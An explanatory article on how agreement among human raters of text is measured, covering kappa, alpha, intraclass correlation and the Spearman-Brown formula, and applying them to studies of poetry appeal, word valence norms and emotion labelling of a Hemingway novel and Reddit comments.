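# Where human raters of text agree and disagree: emotional tone, quality and interpretation

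## What raters are asked, and how their agreement is measured

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same material independently reach the same judgement. Psychologists, examination boards and developers of language software all measure it, because a score that depends mostly on who gave it is a poor guide to the material. Judgements of text range from the mood of a haiku to which of two chatbot answers is better. Studies call the people who make these judgements annotators, coders, judges or raters. Here, "rater" means anyone who judges a text on a question set by someone else.

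The common belief that readers agree on the feeling of a text and disagree on its meaning is hard to test as stated, because "feeling" can refer to several different questions and agreement can be calculated in at least half a dozen ways. Different calculations can give 0.2 and 0.9 for the same set of ratings.

### Five questions about one poem

Ezra Pound's 1913 poem "In a Station of the Metro" reads in full: "The apparition of these faces in the crowd; / Petals on a wet, black bough." A rater might get any of five questions about it. Is the tone positive or negative? What do you feel as you read it? Do you like it? Is it a good poem? What is it about?

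Raters asked about emotional tone judge what feeling the text expresses. Researchers often reduce tone to valence (how positive or negative it is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). The same two scales can describe felt emotion, which is what the rater feels while reading. Felt emotion can differ from tone, as when a reader finds Pound's poem bleak but feels exhilarated after reading it.

People switch between describing a text's tone and describing how it made them feel, without noticing. In his talk *In a Station of the Metro*, at a summer institute of the Academy of American Poets, Doty asked the audience to define the emotion of the poem. One man said sadness. Doty took a woman's remark to suggest something like wonder. Another man said that the emptiness around the faces made him feel small, and another that he felt charged. Sadness and wonder are readings of the tone, while feeling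 small and feeling charged are the listeners' own emotions, so these answers contradict one another less than they seem to.

Liking is how much a rater enjoys a text or finds it appealing. An overall quality judgement is a single score or choice for how good the text is, without separate reasons. Raters often like the texts they judge to be good, but a rater can admire a poem without enjoying it. An interpretive judgement concerns what a text means or implies, such as its theme, a character's motive or an unstated premise. Doty hears renewal and human connection in Pound's two lines, while a rater who focuses on the ghostly sense of "apparition" might say the poem is about death.

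Questionnaires do not always separate emotional tone, quality and interpretation. Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017), in *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, had online readers rate haiku and sonnets for valence, arousal, vividness and aesthetic appeal. The Max Planck Society's account of the study, *Pictures in your head*, explains appeal as how much a person likes the poem, and valence as the positivity or negativity of its theme. A rater who took that definition of valence literally would have to decide what the poem is about before rating how positive it is. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, separated tone from liking more clearly in a study of abstract art. Their raters judged emotional tone by completing the sentence "This image appears…" with a point between happy and sad, and judged liking by choosing a point between "I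 like" and "I do not like this image".

Developers also use overall quality judgements to train language models. A preference pair consists of two texts that answer the same prompt and a rater's choice of the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs so that it can score new text, then use its scores to train a language model.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, one can count the pairs that agree. Four raters form six pairs, so if three call a text positive and one calls it negative, three of the six pairs agree.

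In the invented data below, four raters answer two questions about six short texts. They choose positive or negative for tone, and love, time or nature for theme.

| Text | Tone, raters 1 to 4 | Pairs that agree | Theme, raters 1 to 4 | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pos, pos, pos, pos | 6 of 6 | love, love, love, love | 6 of 6 |
| B | pos, pos, pos, neg | 3 of 6 | time, time, nature, time | 3 of 6 |
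| C | neg, neg, neg, neg | 6 of 6 | nature, nature, nature, time | 3 of 6 |
| D | neg, neg, neg, neg | 6 of 6 | love, time, love, love | 3 of 6 |
| E | pos, pos, pos, pos | 6 of 6 | time, nature, time, nature | 2 of 6 |
| F | neg, neg, pos, neg | 3 of 6 | nature, love, time, nature | 1 of 6 |

On tone, 30 of the 36 pairs agree, a raw agreement of 0.83. On theme, 18 of 36 agree, or 0.50. But raters who answered at random would agree some of the time too, and more often with two answers to choose from than with three. Chance-corrected agreement takes this out. Its general form is

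kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what raters would reach by chance, given how often each answer occurs. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if raters agree less often than chance would have them do.

Fleiss' kappa, the version for several raters, calculates expected agreement from everyone's pooled answers. Half of the 24 tone answers are positive and half negative, so two answers drawn at random match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Kappa for tone is therefore (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67. Each of the three themes occurs eight times in 24 answers, so random answers match with probability 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, and kappa for theme is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25. The raw agreement of 0.50 on theme is a little better than chance, although the same figure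 on tone would have been no better than chance.

Cohen's kappa, the older version, is for exactly two raters and calculates expected agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. Raters 3 and 4 give the same tone to four of the six texts. Rater 3 answers "positive" four times and rater 4 only twice, so the expected agreement is (4/6 × 2/6) + (2/6 × 4/6) = 0.44, and kappa is 0.40. Raters 1 and 2 match on every text, so their kappa is 1. The 0.67 for the whole group doesn't show this difference between pairs.

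Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. This is equivalent to kappa's formula, since disagreement is 1 minus agreement. For the table, alpha is 0.68 on tone and 0.28 on theme, slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because alpha corrects expected disagreement for the small number of answers. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that alpha's appeal is its flexibility. It handles missing answers, and on a numerical scale it can treat a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Weighted kappa makes a similar adjustment for two raters.

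All of these coefficients behave surprisingly when one answer dominates. Suppose two raters label 100 product reviews, and each calls 95 of them positive. They agree on "positive" for 91 reviews and on "negative" for one, and they disagree on the other eight. Raw agreement is 0.92. But two raters who each said "positive" at random 95% of the time would match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. If each rater instead calls 50 of 100 reviews positive, and they again disagree on eight, raw agreement is still 0.92, but kappa is 0.84.

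James calls this the kappa paradox. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which reviews are negative, since the two raters agreed on only one of the nine that either of them called negative. They are therefore nearly useless as a check on each other for someone who wants to find the negative reviews. The 92% agreement is still the right figure for how often a second reader would have given the same label. Some statisticians have designed coefficients that avoid the paradox. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, which treats all answers as equally likely by chance, is 0.84 for the lopsided reviews, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91.

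Tone questions have this problem whenever most of the texts in a collection share the same tone, as elegies or customer complaints would. Preference pairs mostly avoid it if the order of the two texts is random. Each position then wins about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is close to 0.50, and a raw agreement of 65% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.30.

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, cites the usual rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and anything above 0.60 is substantial, but warns against applying it across different circumstances. In the cases above, two raters who agree on 92 reviews in 100 have a kappa well below moderate in one case and a substantial one in the other. Bramley (2007), writing for an examination board in *Quantifying marker agreement*,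 objects that kappa shows whether markers do better than chance, which the board does not doubt. The board wants to know how far they fall short of perfect agreement. The comparison with chance is useful for judgements of poems, where it is often unclear whether raters do better than chance. Even so, if a study reports only kappa, without the raw agreement and the distribution of answers, readers can't tell whether a low value means that the raters often disagreed or that most of the texts fell into one category.

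### Agreement on scales

Raters usually score liking and quality on a scale, say from 1 to 7, and exact matches are too strict a test of agreement on such scores. Stemler distinguishes consensus, where raters give the same score, from consistency, where they put the texts in the same order with similar spacing. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) give an example in which three items have average scores of 3, 4 and 5, and one severe rater gives them 1, 2 and 3. This rater's scores never match the averages but correlate with them perfectly.

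Two raters can also correlate highly while giving different marks. In Bramley's made-up marks out of 20 for an essay, a marker and a senior examiner correlate at 0.90, although several of their marks differ by three or more. A correlation is therefore evidence about how similarly raters rank texts, not how harshly they mark. Differences in harshness matter if a text has to clear a fixed threshold, but hardly at all if one only wants to know which poems people prefer.

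The intraclass correlation puts the matter in terms of variance, the usual measure of how spread out a set of scores is. In its simplest form it is

intraclass correlation = variance between texts / total variance

If raters agreed exactly on every text, all the variance would lie between texts and the coefficient would be 1. If the scores were unrelated to the text, it would be 0. The most important difference between variants of the coefficient is whether the total variance includes differences in raters' severity. The absolute agreement version includes them, so the severe rater above lowers the coefficient, while the consistency version leaves them out. In either version, the coefficient for one rater is called single-rater reliability, which is the share of variance in one rater's scores that reflects differences between texts.

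Another common measure correlates each rater's scores with the mean of everyone else's, then averages the results over raters. Bruder and colleagues call it "mean-minus-one". It is easy to interpret as how closely one person's ratings follow the general opinion. It is higher than the average correlation between pairs of raters because averaging many people's scores removes much of the individual noise. With a large panel it approaches the square root of the pairwise figure, so raters who correlate at 0.20 with one another will correlate at about 0.45 with the group mean, and 0.40 becomes 0.63. Readers comparing papers that use different measures can easily mistake this gap for a difference between the raters.

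### From one rater to a panel

Averaging several raters' scores for each text has a much larger effect. The variance between texts stays the same, but differences peculiar to individual raters partly cancel out. With k raters, the rest of the variance shrinks to 1/k of its original size.

Take a single-rater reliability of 0.05, so that 5% of the variance in one person's scores lies between texts and 95% comes from elsewhere. Average five raters and the 0.95 shrinks to 0.19, which makes the reliability of the mean 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or about 0.21. With fifty raters the 0.95 shrinks to 0.019 and the reliability rises to 0.72. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the same calculation in general form, with r for the single-rater reliability:

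reliability of the mean of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The result is the average-rating reliability, which estimates how closely the mean scores would match those of a second panel of the same size drawn from the same population. The increase from 0.05 to 0.72 comes from averaging the ratings, and any two individual raters still agree very little.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known list of 353 word pairs that thirteen people had scored for similarity of meaning. Reliability was 0.59 for a single rater's scores and 0.95 for the mean of all thirteen. They then collected the ratings again twice, with thirteen judgements per pair each time. The two new sets of means agreed at 0.94, and the reliability forecast from only two ratings per pair was close to the observed reliability at every panel size. They recommend that researchers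 publish both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the average-rating figure describes the data people use.

The gap between the agreement of group averages and the agreement of individuals is widest for judgments of taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 people online how much beauty they felt in photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person scored one of four sets of 225 photographs (900 in all) on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers split the raters into random halves a thousand times, the mean scores of the two halves had an average correlation of 0.976. The average correlation between individual raters was 0.40, but it varied widely from pair to pair (a standard deviation of 0.16), and a few pairs had negative correlations.

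Both numbers are correct, and the formula connects them. The smallest of the four groups had 104 raters, and for half that group, 52 people, the formula converts a single-rater figure of 0.40 into 0.97. Someone could therefore cite this study for the claim that people agree almost perfectly about beauty or for the claim that they agree only moderately. The figure for mean ratings, 0.97, is useful to a researcher who needs beautiful and ugly pictures for an experiment, but 0.40 is the relevant figure for whether individual readers or viewers agree with each other.

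Psychologists often report the higher kind of figure as Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. When raters are treated as the items of a test, Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of their average rating, so it rises with the number of raters. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, warn that eighty raters who correlate at only 0.10 would reach an alpha of 0.90. Bruder and colleagues show the effect in real data. Their 62 listeners rated how much they liked 330 recordings of singing and speech. Across five vocal styles, the correlation of one listener with the rest was between 0.36 and 0.54, while Cronbach's alpha was between 0.90 and 0.95. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation, which fall when raters differ in severity, were lower than either.

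The Spearman-Brown formula holds only if added raters are like the ones already on the panel. That assumption is reasonable for strangers recruited through one website, less so for a mixed group, and doubtful for LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five LLM judges from different providers and presents the result as an upper bound for that reason.

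### Separating shared taste from private taste

If two people's ratings of how much they like a set of poems correlate at only 0.20, they may have firm but different preferences, or they may both have answered so carelessly that neither would give the same scores next week. One rating per person per text isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so researchers need to have the same people rate the same texts again.

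When raters rate the same texts more than once, a researcher can estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each of four sources. The text part is the liking or disliking that raters share. The rater part is how generous or severe each rater is overall. The text-by-rater part is a rater's stable departure from the shared ranking, as when one reader consistently prefers a sonnet that others find dull. The remaining variation, which does not repeat from one rating to the next, is counted as error.

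In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract paintings for liking and 100 pictures of male faces for attractiveness, then repeated the ratings a week later. Half of them rated by their own taste and half by what they thought others would like. The figures below are for those who used their own taste.

| Part of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
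|---|---|---|
| Picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Picture-by-rater (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Shared taste is the part of stable preferences that raters have in common, and private taste the part that is each rater's own. The beholder index, which the psychologist Hönekopp introduced for facial attractiveness, expresses private taste as a proportion of the two together:

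beholder index = text-by-rater variance / (text-by-rater variance + text variance)

For the paintings, the index is 46.5 / (46.5 + 15.9), or about 0.74, so roughly three quarters of stable preference is private. For the faces, it is 0.36. The index excludes error, so careless raters do not by themselves make taste look private.

The rater component is hard to interpret, because someone who gives low scores to everything may use the scale harshly or may enjoy paintings less than other people do. Hönekopp therefore offered a second index that counts the rater variance as private taste, adding it to both the numerator and the denominator. This raises the figure only slightly for the paintings, from 0.74 to 0.79, but much more for the voices in Bruder and colleagues' study, where the range across the five styles rises from 0.59–0.75 to 0.80–0.90. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape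 impressions from voices and faces* counts only the interaction as personal, because the rater component is ambiguous. That seems the safer convention, since general harshness does not change which text a person prefers.

Brielmann and Pelli reached a similar split with a simpler method. In a follow-up, 59 people rated a smaller set of the photographs twice. The squared correlation between a person's two sets of ratings averaged 0.77, while the squared correlation between different people in the main study averaged 0.19. They treated these figures as shares of variance and attributed 19% to shared taste, 58% to private taste (the difference between 0.77 and 0.19) and 23% to unrepeatable variation.

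The squaring is somewhat suspect because, if each score is a sum of parts, the plain correlation between two raters already equals the shared proportion of the variance, apart from differences in severity. The painting data support this. With the rater and session terms set aside, the picture part is 0.19 of the remaining variance, and Leder and colleagues found that their raters correlated at about 0.2. A squared correlation measures how much of the variance in one person's scores could be predicted from another person's. Without the squaring, shared taste would make up nearly half of stable preference in the photograph data (about 0.40 out of 0.88), rather than the quarter given by the published method. Kramer and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in ratings of the attractiveness of strangers' faces. Squared correlations put shared taste at 37% and the beholder index put it at 69%,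 partly because the index leaves out error.

The interval between the two ratings also matters. The women in Leder and colleagues' study waited a week, but the photograph raters went straight from one block to the next. Some of what looks like stable private taste after a few minutes may be memory of the earlier answer.

The same arithmetic applies to questions about tone or theme as to questions about liking. There, the text-by-rater part is a stable personal reading, as when one rater hears irony in a poem both times and others hear none. Unless raters answer the same question more than once, such readings can't be told apart from slips of attention.

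### Why coefficients from different studies do not line up

Several problems make it hard to rank a kappa for tone from one paper against an intraclass correlation for theme from another, and only one of them is easy to fix.

The Spearman-Brown formula, applied in reverse, gives the reliability of a single rater, but it needs both the reliability of the average rating and the number of raters. Leder and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for the paintings, with about 47 raters in each group, which implies a single-rater reliability of 0.20.

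Measured reliability depends on the range of texts being rated. Bramley stresses that reliability is a ratio of true variance to observed variance, so it is a property of a set of scores, not of the raters. Suppose that differences between poems contribute a variance of 1 and everything else contributes a variance of 3. The intraclass correlation is then 1/4, or 0.25. If the same raters, with the same habits and noise, judge a set of poems whose quality is spread twice as widely, the variance between poems becomes 4 and the coefficient rises to 4/7, or 0.57. In the extreme case where an examiner gives every essay the same mark, another marker's correlation with that examiner is zero, however close their marks are.

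Leder and colleagues, for example, ran pilot ratings to choose paintings with a good spread of liking. Kramer and colleagues suspect that their beholder index for attractiveness was lower than Hönekopp's (0.31 compared with 0.49) partly because their faces ranged in age from about 20 to 70, while Hönekopp's stopped at 37. Student raters would tend to agree that the older faces were less attractive. A study that mixes prize-winning sonnets with doggerel will likewise find more agreement on quality than one that uses only the prize-winners.

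Answer formats and base rates also distort measures of agreement. Exact agreement is easier to reach with two options than with seven, and merging options after the ratings are collected changes the coefficient. Stemler notes that counting scores one point apart as agreement on a four-point scale almost guarantees a figure around 90%. In Stemler's view, kappas from different studies cannot be meaningfully compared unless the answers occur in the same proportions.

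Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the texts, the raters and the scale can stay fixed while only the question changes. Specker and colleagues made this kind of comparison for art, having the same hundred students rate whole abstract artworks on fourteen seven-point scales, in two sessions at least two days apart. Shared judgement outweighed private judgement on whether a work appeared warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad. It did not on the other eleven scales, which included liking and, more surprisingly, whether the work appeared negative or positive. The students rated only three artworks, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals for the beholder index, so small differences between scales may not mean much.

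## Emotional tone: agreement on positive or negative, disagreement on finer labels

Belfi and colleagues asked the same readers about tone and liking, so agreement on the two can be compared directly. The more than 400 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. According to Pacific Standard's *What Makes a Poem Really Pop?*, each read a series of either haiku or sonnets and answered four questions about each poem on scales from 0 to 100. The 111 haiku were by the Japanese poets Basho, Buson and Issa and the American novelist Richard Wright. The 16 sonnets ranged from the sixteenth century to the 2010s.

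In Belfi and colleagues' study, readers generally agreed about valence, for both haiku and sonnets, but disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing and which had vivid imagery. The abstract gives no coefficients for valence or appeal, so it shows that agreement was higher for valence but not by how much.

The wording of the questions probably raised agreement on valence. *Research offers insight into poetry's aesthetic appeal* (2017), from Belfi's university, Missouri S&T, gives the valence question as "How positive or negative is the content of this poem?" Its example is that a poem about death might be negative and one about beautiful flowers positive. A reader could therefore rate a serene haiku about death as negative for its subject alone, which is easier to agree on than its tone. The arousal question, "How relaxing or stimulating is this poem?", is closer to felt emotion.

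More positive poems were generally more appealing, but vividness was the stronger predictor of appeal. Readers disagreed about how vivid the poems were, which is at least part of why they disagreed about appeal despite agreeing on valence. Arousal had no clear relationship to appeal. Frame, Mehl and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Sensory Modality on Aesthetic Judgments of Poetry*, asked 233 people the same kinds of questions about poems they read, heard, or read and heard together. Agreement on appeal was again low. Their abstract gives no result for agreement on valence, so the replication covers only the finding on appeal.

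### Valence and arousal in words and sentences

Studies of single-word ratings provide the coefficients that the poetry studies lack. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected ratings from 1,827 people on nine-point scales. Raters judged all the words in a list of about 350 on a single dimension, which was valence, arousal or dominance (from feeling controlled to feeling in control).

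The instructions asked raters to report "how you felt while reading each word". But the average list took 14 minutes, or about 2.4 seconds a word, which is probably too little time for a word like "jail" to make anyone unhappy. Many raters may instead have judged the emotion the word expresses.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Average standard deviation of the ratings for one word | 1.68 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
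| Single-rater reliability, if the first row describes panels of 20 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Split-half reliability is the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the panel. Most words had between 18 and 30 ratings, so the single-rater values in the last row were calculated by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse for a panel of 20. If the published figures describe half-panels of 10 instead, those values become 0.52, 0.18 and 0.25. Either way, one person's valence ratings are roughly three times as reliable as their arousal ratings.

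The words used could explain part of this gap, because only 20% of them scored above the midpoint for arousal, and a narrow range lowers reliability. But the standard deviation of a word's ratings measures how much people disagree about that word, regardless of how much the words differ from one another. These standard deviations are more than a third larger for arousal than for valence, so people do differ more about what is exciting.

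The data cleaning does not seem to have caused the gap either. The researchers reversed the scores of raters whose answers ran opposite to the average (some had apparently indicated that "jail" made them very happy), then removed raters whose scores still barely correlated with it. This raises reliability on every scale because it removes people who disagree with the majority. But the researchers kept 95% of the valence ratings and only 89% of the arousal ratings, so the cleaning probably narrowed the gap.

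Agreement on valence also depends on the word. Raters agreed more on strongly positive and strongly negative words than on neutral ones, partly because a word can average close to 1 on a nine-point scale only if nearly everyone gives it a low score. Raters disagreed more on swear words, taboo words and sexual terms than on other words with the same average rating.

When people rate sentences rather than single words, they do not always agree more on valence than on arousal. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) lists Krippendorff's alpha for several collections. In EmoBank, which has 10,062 sentences from letters, blogs, essays, fiction, newspapers and travel guides with ten raters for each, alpha is 0.34 for valence, 0.25 for arousal and 0.22 for dominance. Valence's lead is smaller there than in the word ratings. In a set of 2,895 Facebook posts, alpha is lower for valence (0.72) than for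 arousal (0.82). Only two people rated those posts, and a shared habit, such as treating exclamation marks as a sign of excitement, could account for the result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that agreement is always higher on valence.

Agreement on valence also varies considerably between collections. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.67 for Fiction4, a collection of literary sentences in English and Danish from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. That is nearly twice the figure for EmoBank, so literary language doesn't by itself make valence hard to judge. The range of texts might explain the difference. EmoBank's essays include a brief history of steel in northeastern Ohio, and raters have little tone to agree on in a collection with many sentences like that. The number of raters doesn't explain the difference, because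 adding similar raters does not raise alpha.

Raters who disagree about valence seldom see opposite tones. In *FinnSentiment* (2020), a corpus of Finnish social media, raters labelled sentences positive, neutral or negative. Of the 3,267 sentences that one rater called positive, a second rater called 81% positive, 17% neutral and 2% negative. The corpus's version of alpha gives a positive-neutral mismatch the same weight as a positive-negative one. Much of the measured disagreement on valence is therefore over whether a sentence is neutral.

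### Naming the emotion in a novel

Many projects ask raters to name the emotion in a text instead of rating how positive or negative it is. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied this kind of labelling across a whole novel, Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants read the book, then went through it again in order, labelling 1,677 units of about a sentence each. For each unit, they could choose "no emotion" or up to three of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. The eight come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who arranged them in a wheel with related emotions side by side.

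Alpha for these three raters ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, and even the highest figure is poor by the usual rules of thumb. One would expect them to agree better than most raters because their backgrounds were so similar. All three were women in their mid-twenties from the same research group. According to *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026), the first report on these ratings, they were also native English speakers studying language technology or a neighbouring field.

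Öhman and colleagues report the alphas but doubt that they mean much for a task in which several labels can be right at once. Two of the raters, here called raters 1 and 3, labelled most of the book. They entered the same emotion first for 42% of passages and had at least one emotion in common for 62%. Raters did not necessarily enter the emotion they thought most important first, so some of the disagreement on first labels was only about order.

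Chance could account for much of the 62% agreement. When either of these raters labelled a passage, they used about two labels on average. Two people who each picked two of eight emotions at random would share at least one label 46% of the time, but would enter the same first label only 12.5% of the time. Both figures would be higher if the raters used some emotions much more than others, as they probably did. Counting partial matches removes some spurious disagreement but also makes chance agreement much more likely.

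The remaining disagreements follow a pattern. Öhman and colleagues measured how labels overlapped using lift, the rate at which two labels coincide divided by the rate expected if they were unrelated. When rater 1 chose anger, rater 3 chose disgust 2.41 times as often as usual. Each of these raters also tended to apply both labels to the same passage. A passage that one of them called angry and the other disgusted may express a hostility that fits both words.

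Fear and anticipation overlapped differently. When rater 1 chose fear, rater 3 chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual, but each rater used the two labels together less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated the labels as alternatives. For example, an old man alone in a small boat, waiting for the sharks to return, can be afraid or expectant, and a rater who picks one label may see no need to add the other. The evidence for this pair is weaker because when rater 1 chose anticipation, rater 3 chose fear slightly less often than usual.

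Finer labels can also reveal mixed tones that a single valence score would hide. Rater 3 combined anger with joy 1.31 times as often as expected, while rater 1 never combined them. In the shorter texts of BRIGHTER, a much larger collection of emotion ratings, raters hardly ever combined such opposites, and anger and happiness occurred together at about a fifth of the expected rate. How much agreement improves when researchers merge emotion labels into positive and negative is a separate question about answer format.

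### What blanks do to agreement

Rater 2 named an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages and rarely added a second. Öhman and colleagues show how much this matters with F1, a measure of overlap. For two raters and one emotion it is

F1 = 2 × passages both label / (passages rater A labels + passages rater B labels)

Suppose one rater marks 400 passages as sad, and another marks 40 of those 400 and leaves the rest blank. The two never contradict each other, but F1 is 80 / 440, or 0.18, because the calculation treats each of the 360 blanks as a judgment that the passage is not sad. The figures below are averages over the eight emotions.

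| Raters | All 1,677 passages | The 184 passages that rater 2 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Without the blanks, agreement with rater 2 rises almost fivefold, to 0.39. But agreement between raters 1 and 3 also rises on the same 184 passages, which rater 2's blanks can't explain. Rater 2 apparently picked out passages whose emotion was plainer, so 0.39 shouldn't be treated as the true agreement. The best guide to how well two people agree on the novel when both do the task is the 0.38 between raters 1 and 3 on the whole book.

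The alphas for the separate emotions would be distorted in the same way if the analyst counted blanks as "this emotion is absent". Krippendorff's alpha can skip missing answers, but only if the records distinguish a skipped passage from one the rater judged to have no emotion. The Hemingway raters had a "no emotion" option, so a blank was not a judgement. Rater 2 may have been inattentive or may have thought most of Hemingway's sentences were too plain to label. Öhman and Koufakou found that a model trained without rater 2's labels was slightly worse at predicting emotions, which suggests that the labels were not just the result of carelessness.

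### Whether an emotion is there, and how strong it is

Raters who choose from a list of emotions may disagree because one noticed a trace of fear and another thought it too faint to mention. The English part of BRIGHTER contains 5,655 short texts with 5 to 30 ratings each, and every rater scored each of six emotions from 0 (absent) to 3. This let Öhman and colleagues separate disagreement over whether an emotion is present from disagreement over its strength among the raters who saw it.

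For presence, they used binary entropy, a measure of how evenly a group splits between two answers:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of raters who gave the emotion any score above 0. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the group splits in half. It averaged 0.222 for anger, 0.400 for sadness, 0.432 for surprise and 0.457 for fear or anxiety.

To measure disagreement about an emotion's strength, they took the texts in which at least three raters saw the emotion, ignored scores of zero, and calculated the average distance between pairs of scores as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The result varied little between emotions, from 0.166 for happiness to 0.217 for sadness.

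Disagreement over whether fear is present and disagreement over how strong it is are measured with different formulas, so a value about twice as high for presence doesn't show that people disagree about twice as much over it. If nine of ten raters see fear in a text and one does not, the entropy is 0.47. If all ten see fear, and nine score it 2 and one scores it 3, the average distance is only 0.10. In both cases, one rater differs from the rest by one point on the scale, but the formulas give very different values. The measures also cover different texts, since the one for strength leaves out those where almost nobody saw the emotion.

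Comparisons between emotions on the same measure are safer. Disagreement over whether an emotion is present is about twice as high for fear as for anger, while disagreement over its strength varies little between emotions. The result for anger may partly reflect how rare it is. If anger is obviously absent from most of the texts, raters will agree on its absence in hundreds of cases, and the average entropy will be low even if they disagree a lot about the few angry texts.

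### How many labels, and where one emotion ends

GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, has a much longer list of labels (27 emotions plus neutral) and enough raters to compare their habits. It contains 211,225 sets of labels from 82 people, each with an identifier. Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels each rater gave a comment with the average for the other raters of the same comment, so that raters would not seem inclined to give more labels merely because they were given more emotional comments.

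Most raters applied about as many labels per comment as their colleagues. Among the 76 raters with enough comparisons, the middle half ranged from 0.12 fewer labels than the others to 0.10 more. One rater applied nearly two extra labels per comment, and the next highest applied about 0.7 extra. Applying more labels has much the same effect as leniency on a numerical scale. A rater who adds "annoyance" and "disapproval" to every "anger" will disagree with a colleague who chooses only "anger", even if both read the comment the same way.

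How freely raters apply labels apparently doesn't fully explain how they distinguish between similar emotions. Öhman and colleagues studied six pairs of neighbouring emotions, including anger and annoyance, joy and excitement, and sadness and grief. For each pair, they calculated how often each rater applied both labels to a comment compared with others who saw it, then adjusted for how freely that rater applied labels overall. Some raters used both labels unusually often for one pair and unusually rarely for another.

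This is probably the main reason that long lists of emotions produce low agreement, though the evidence is only observational. If a list includes both "sadness" and "grief", two raters can choose different labels even when they agree about the text. Some of the disagreement between raters must be chance, and Öhman and colleagues warn against treating these habits as stable personality traits.

Raters also differed in how often they declined to choose an emotion. GoEmotions let them mark a comment as very unclear instead. They did so in 1.6% of all judgements, but the share ranged from zero to nearly 13% among raters with at least 100 judgements.

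### Do outsiders who agree get it right?

Raters who agree could still all be wrong about what the writer meant to express. But when two raters contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, so low agreement limits how accurate the raters can be overall.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared writers' emotion labels for their own posts with outsiders' labels. They had 123 social media users submit screenshots of 729 recent posts and mark every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed each post expressed. Six outsiders then labeled each post using the same screenshots and list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

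The outsiders' majority labels matched the authors' labels poorly, with Cohen's kappa ranging from about 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Agreement was highest for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realization, relief and approval. Raters who resembled the author did only slightly better than the others, with an average F1 of 0.32 compared with 0.28. Grouping the emotions into seven broad families raised the F1 scores to 0.47 and 0.45, so confusion between similar emotions explains only part of the mismatch. But the seven families still separate joy from love and anger from sadness, and many mismatches were between two positive or two negative emotions, so the low scores are weak evidence that outsiders misread valence.

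Measuring how often the outsiders agreed with each other would have given a more favorable result. Averaged across the 27 emotions on the list, all the human raters of a post agreed on whether an emotion was present 70% of the time. Much of this was agreement that an emotion was absent, which is easy with such a long list. For example, raters were unanimous 87% of the time for remorse and grief, almost certainly because few posts expressed either.

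The five LLM judges in the study, all models from 2024 or earlier, are a clearer example of agreement without accuracy. They were unanimous 84% of the time, and their average F1 against the authors' labels was 0.40. This was higher than the human raters' score, but only because the models named more emotions. They identified half of the emotions the authors had marked, compared with 29% for the human raters most like the authors, while their labels were no more likely to be correct (38% for both). By majority vote, the models labeled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors, so they mostly agreed that there was some emotion in posts whose authors had reported none.

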